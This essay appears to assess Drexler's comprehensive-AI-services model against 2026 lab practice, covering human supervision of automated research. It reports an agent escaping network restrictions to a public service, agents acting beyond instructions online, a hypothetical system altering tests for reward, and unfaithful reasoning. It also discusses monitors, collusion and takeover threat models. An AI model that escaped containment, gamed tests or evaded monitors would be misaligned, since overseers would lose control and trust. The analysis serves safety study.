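The division of labour fits his model much less well. Drexler expected different systems to do different research tasks, but here one general system plans, programs, runs experiments and directs its own copies. The company probably also sells this system. In 2019 Drexler saw little reason for an online translator to contain the tools for developing AI, but the model that translates a customer's letter may now also be able to improve the code that trains its successor.

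*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, attributes the mismatch to Drexler's neglect of foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler said in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he also saw some support for his model in foundation models, because developers can easily adapt a model with general abilities to fill a narrow role. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

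This claim is weaker than the one Drexler made in 2019, and easier to defend. Version 1 is general, and it is an agent in the ordinary sense that it plans and acts. To be an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, it would also have to pursue its own improvement as a goal, keep that goal from one job to the next, and control the changes. Training a successor requires none of this, because the researcher's request supplies the goal.

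### How laboratories divided the work in 2026

Drexler's later essays are mainly about how AI systems are organised. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he described general models that direct specialised agents, and wrote that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observed that multi-component systems had become dominant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited Drexler in the newsletter Import AI (2026) with realising before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first reach people as many interacting services rather than as one independent agent.

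The laboratories' accounts of their own work partly fit Drexler's model. At Anthropic, agents delegate hours of work to other agents, and a separate automated reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code. OpenAI researchers run several agents at once, and those agents start others. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's agents did more of every kind of research work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements. The agents' work is divided into separate roles, as Drexler described, but at Anthropic the worker and the reviewer are both Claude models.

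Even general models are much better at some research tasks than at others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Such uneven results give a laboratory good reason to automate research task by task, as Drexler expected.

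Whole research projects are harder still. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to discover a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. At best, the agents achieved 15% of that technique's performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test covers only one technique so far, but it gives no sign that one of these agents could run the whole loop alone.

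Models are getting better at choosing what to try next, which was central to Gwern's argument. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had instead chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

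The number of agents on a project does not determine whether it fits Drexler's model. Suppose a laboratory gives 10,000 agents one mathematical problem, and a computer can check any proof they find. The task is bounded, like those Drexler had in mind, but the agents could be 10,000 separate services or one system running in 10,000 places, depending on whether they share a model, a memory and a plan. AI research is less well defined than this problem, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and often have no final proof to check.

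OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision. This counts against Drexler's argument about demand, because a leading company thinks a broadly capable researcher is worth trying to build. Such a system could still take its goals from people, but only if its developers keep control of what it works on and what it changes.

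## Whether people can supervise the loop and keep it safe

A laboratory that lets AI do its research still needs people to decide what the AI works on and to stop it if something goes wrong. People are slow, so a company racing its competitors might be tempted to remove them. Drexler thought this worry confused two kinds of work.

Basic research improves algorithms, network designs, training methods and research tools. Drexler argued that this recursive loop need not affect the outside world directly, because its results go back into the research. Application development happens outside the loop and uses those results to build systems that act in the world, such as software that drives a car. Because speed depends mainly on basic research and danger arises mainly from applications, developers could let the research run at full speed and still direct each application closely. Drexler saw this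 direction as part of the design work rather than a burden. An AI that helps to design a spacecraft, for example, has to talk to its client to find out what the client wants.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler also distinguished three roles for people. Participation means carrying out a step inside the loop, which may have to wait for the person to finish. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results so that the research produces something useful. Monitoring means watching things such as information flows, computer use and the abilities of finished components, so that people can intervene if something looks unsafe.

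Suppose an automated system devises and tests a new training method every hour. If a person participates by spending another hour approving each method before the system can start on the next, the system runs at half speed. A person can guide the system without interrupting it by reviewing the results every Friday and adjusting how it scores new methods. A colleague can also monitor its network traffic without delaying it, unless there is a reason to stop it. Drexler concluded that developers could give up participation to gain speed and keep guidance and monitoring.

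This works only if nothing irreversible happens before somebody reacts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the run. In that hour, the system in the example would test one more training method, but a system with a one-minute cycle would test sixty. If the research cannot affect the outside world, people can discard those sixty results. If it can, someone may need to approve risky steps in advance, and the loop has to wait for people again.

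### Whether research stays apart from the world

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The agent was working on a search task and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work was safe enough. The safety case rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

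Drexler had expected the separation to follow from the nature of the work, since a program that compares network designs doesn't need to contact anyone. But laboratories now train general models by having them search, write programs and use tools, so a training run can be basic research by Drexler's definition and still contain an agent that acts much like a finished application. Engineers have to build a barrier to keep that agent away from the outside world, and the barrier had a gap in September.

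OpenAI responded by strengthening the barrier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI went back to training with the research more isolated than before, which suggests that Drexler's separation is still workable. But someone has to maintain that separation and test it against increasingly capable models.

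The middle stage, use inside the company, fits his division less well. Staff use new models to help develop the next ones, so this use belongs to the research loop, but it also gives the models access to real code and computers. A laboratory that closely supervises only its public products would miss this use.

Monitoring can leave the loop at full speed when it finds nothing, but a company that acts on what it finds will sometimes lose days or weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expected to "hit pause" again. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier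 run that uses reinforcement learning. In Drexler's terms this would be participation, because the run would have to wait for people to finish the document.

### Whether optimisation keeps a system on task

Besides supervision, Drexler relied on strong optimisation. He argued that it makes a system safer by narrowing it to its task, as with the translator, because computation spent on anything else is wasted. Just as a race car has no room for a busload of people, optimised components of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

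His conditions for this were that the task must have limits in space, time and scope, and that resource use and unwanted side effects must count against success. He thought AI services would naturally meet these conditions. The general models that laboratories now use meet them only in part, because developers deliberately build one model to do many things.

Shah raised a different problem. Even training for a specialised, bounded task might produce an inner optimiser, meaning a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Developers select the system for good results in training, but its goal may differ from theirs and lead it to behave differently elsewhere. Drexler's argument about wasted computation partly addresses this, because elaborate scheming takes computation. The argument is weaker if a general tendency to pursue goals also makes the system good at its task.

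Donald Hobson, a reader, doubted that narrow training would keep a system from trying to escape its restrictions. Shah replied that a system gets good at things by practising them. Its first attempts to escape would fail and wouldn't help with the task, he argued, so training would discourage them. Hobson answered that a system so easily discouraged would not be very intelligent, since people can succeed at a new plan on the first try. The September incident shows that training on a search task does not always keep an agent within its limits, though it doesn't show how much practice an agent needs.

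The race-car comparison also relies on the assumption that a good score means the job was done. Suppose developers reward a coding system for every test its program passes. The system can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by altering the tests. If altering the tests takes less effort, stronger optimisation makes the system more likely to do that. Optimisation narrows a system to whatever its developers measure, which is only a stand-in for the task. Penalising side effects helps with those the grader can detect.

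Drexler wanted to improve the grading with AI models that predict what people would approve of, trained on news, history, law, fiction and challenges that the public invents. Such a model could flag a plan whose expected result is terrible. He acknowledged that the model might miss consequences that nobody predicted.

OpenAI has had more trouble with tasks that have looser limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work, which could solve hard, open-ended problems by persisting with them. That persistence also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Condon describes another case, in which OpenAI agents found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission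 and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. Drexler could fairly reply that his argument was about bounded tasks. But that protects people only if companies stick to bounded tasks, and they have a reason not to, because long, open-ended tasks are valuable.

Drexler also expected developers to learn from failures while these were still small. Small aircraft crashed before large ones, and he thought AI would follow the same pattern. OpenAI's response to the long-running model fits this expectation, since it used the model's failures to build new tests. But Drexler added that if existing computers are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI, change could be faster than in any earlier technology. Developers would then have less time between the small failures and the large ones.

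### Whether a stop button is enough

People may also lose control by handing over decisions. Drexler accepted that competition would push people to let AI make fast tactical choices, for example in missile defence or financial trading. He saw much less pressure to hand over strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. A strategy that people set slowly can still be carried out quickly. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy allows for an immediate response.

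Ngo expected the pressure for efficiency to reduce human involvement anyway. Shah thought people would stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time, perhaps as chief executives with AI advisers. The adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would check that its advice made sense, much as a driver follows Google Maps but notices if the route leads down a closed road. Ngo replied that being "in the loop" in this sense made no difference, because the AI would act on its own while a person stood ready to stop it. The AI would have the role of today's chief executive, with people as the board of directors.

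Shah answered that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they could expect over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal. That is true, but a board can control an executive because its members understand the business, can read the accounts and can hire outside auditors. If the people running an AI research programme can no longer tell a good proposal from a bad one, they may still be able to stop the work, but they cannot really guide it. Ngo's objection therefore weakens the case that people can guide the research more than the case that they can monitor it.

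Drexler's answer to this loss of understanding was to have separate AI systems criticise plans, compare rival designs and warn people of problems. He thought collusion among them would be easy to prevent if they were diverse enough. This gives a laboratory a reason not to let copies of one model do both the research and the review. Research mentioned by Fortune has also shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals, which makes monitoring less reliable.

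### Whether defences would come before dangerous agents

Drexler expected superintelligent services to be available before anyone built a dangerous AGI agent, and he wanted to use the time in between to prepare. AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defences, in simulations that deliberately favoured the attackers. People would then install the defences that had held up, using far more resources than any attacker could assemble, and watch for physical capabilities that could become a threat. A hostile superintelligent agent that appeared later could then be unable to take over. Drexler admitted that this sketch left open how powerful countries would agree on such a system. He also acknowledged that fast progress could open wide gaps between competing groups, in which case the leader might have the best defences and the others might have reason to fear it.

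Wei Dai asked where the period of "unopposed preparation" would come from. Once advanced services existed, someone could combine several into an agent or use them to design one. If people did this straight away, agents would arrive almost as soon as the services, leaving no time to build defences.

Shah suggested that Drexler would see little reason to hurry, because services could already do anything an agent could, so building an agent would not give anyone enough of an advantage to take over the world. Shah did not fully accept this argument, since he expected unified agents to work better. Dai found the answer hard to reconcile with Drexler's own plan, because if an agent were no more capable than the services around it, ordinary policing and military defence would be enough and nobody would need an elaborate programme of preparation.

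Drexler's report says that AGI agents, unlike services, require "conceptual breakthroughs". Shah argued in support that existing training methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and that nobody knew how to extend them to very long-term goals. Dai replied that nobody knew how to do many of the other things on the way to comprehensive services either, and asked why this breakthrough should come last. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that this breakthrough was harder in some fundamental way but could not say why, and agreed that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

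Dai then described a simple system in which a service that makes plans is connected to one that carries them out, and both are connected to the internet. Shah thought Drexler would not call this an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal. People could still read the plan and check it against a model of human approval before it was carried out. But Dai imagined a builder in a hurry who would remove those checks and have the planner write directly for the service that carries out the plans.

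Developments since then favour Dai on timing. Companies now routinely sell models that plan, run programs and use the internet, and combining these abilities seems to have needed no separate breakthrough. But the models still mostly work on tasks that people give them, which supports Shah's distinction.

Peter McCluskey, another participant in the discussion, thought Drexler would keep the most dangerous planning services away from the public. Senior decision-makers would have access to them and would restrict everyone else's. McCluskey saw no obvious danger in combining the weaker services available to the public, such as a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover. But he had looked for risks for only a few minutes, and he wanted a better reason to think such combinations were safe. He also conceded that the scheme depends on relatively responsible organisations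 developing comprehensive services well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. He considered this plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

Even responsible developers might build dangerous services before the protective ones. Dai argued that many protective services need broad judgement, whereas many dangerous ones need only technical skill. A service that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society has few past cases to learn from and must reason about a new situation. A service that solves technical problems could help create that technology much sooner. Shah had hoped that developers could build services to look for such disruptions and for people's blind spots, but had no detailed account of how. Shah agreed with Dai that crucial protective services might arrive late and that restricting access to the simpler services they build on would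 be hard.

This objection is harder to answer than the one about assembling an agent, because it applies even if nobody builds one. Services that follow instructions perfectly could still give people dangerous technologies before the means to manage them.

### The risks Drexler accepted

Drexler conceded several of these points himself. He wrote that comprehensive services would lower the barriers to building AGI agents, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought automated research could lead to AGI but didn't have to, so people who continue that research without building AGI need to know which features make a system dangerous. He hoped that services would help them find out, and help control any agents that somebody built.

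Some danger would remain because services that work closely together might begin to behave like an agent, even if their developers did not intend it. Drexler called for more research on how to prevent this. People might also deliberately build adaptable systems with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible. Drexler thought these systems posed particularly difficult problems.

Other risks come from services that work as their owners want. Criminals or hostile governments could use them to do harm, though defenders could use them too. A service that helps one person may threaten another's job, privacy or security. Companies could also build products that please people while harming them, as some already do with addictive games and messages chosen for appeal rather than truth. Customers approve of such products, so a model that predicts approval might not flag them.
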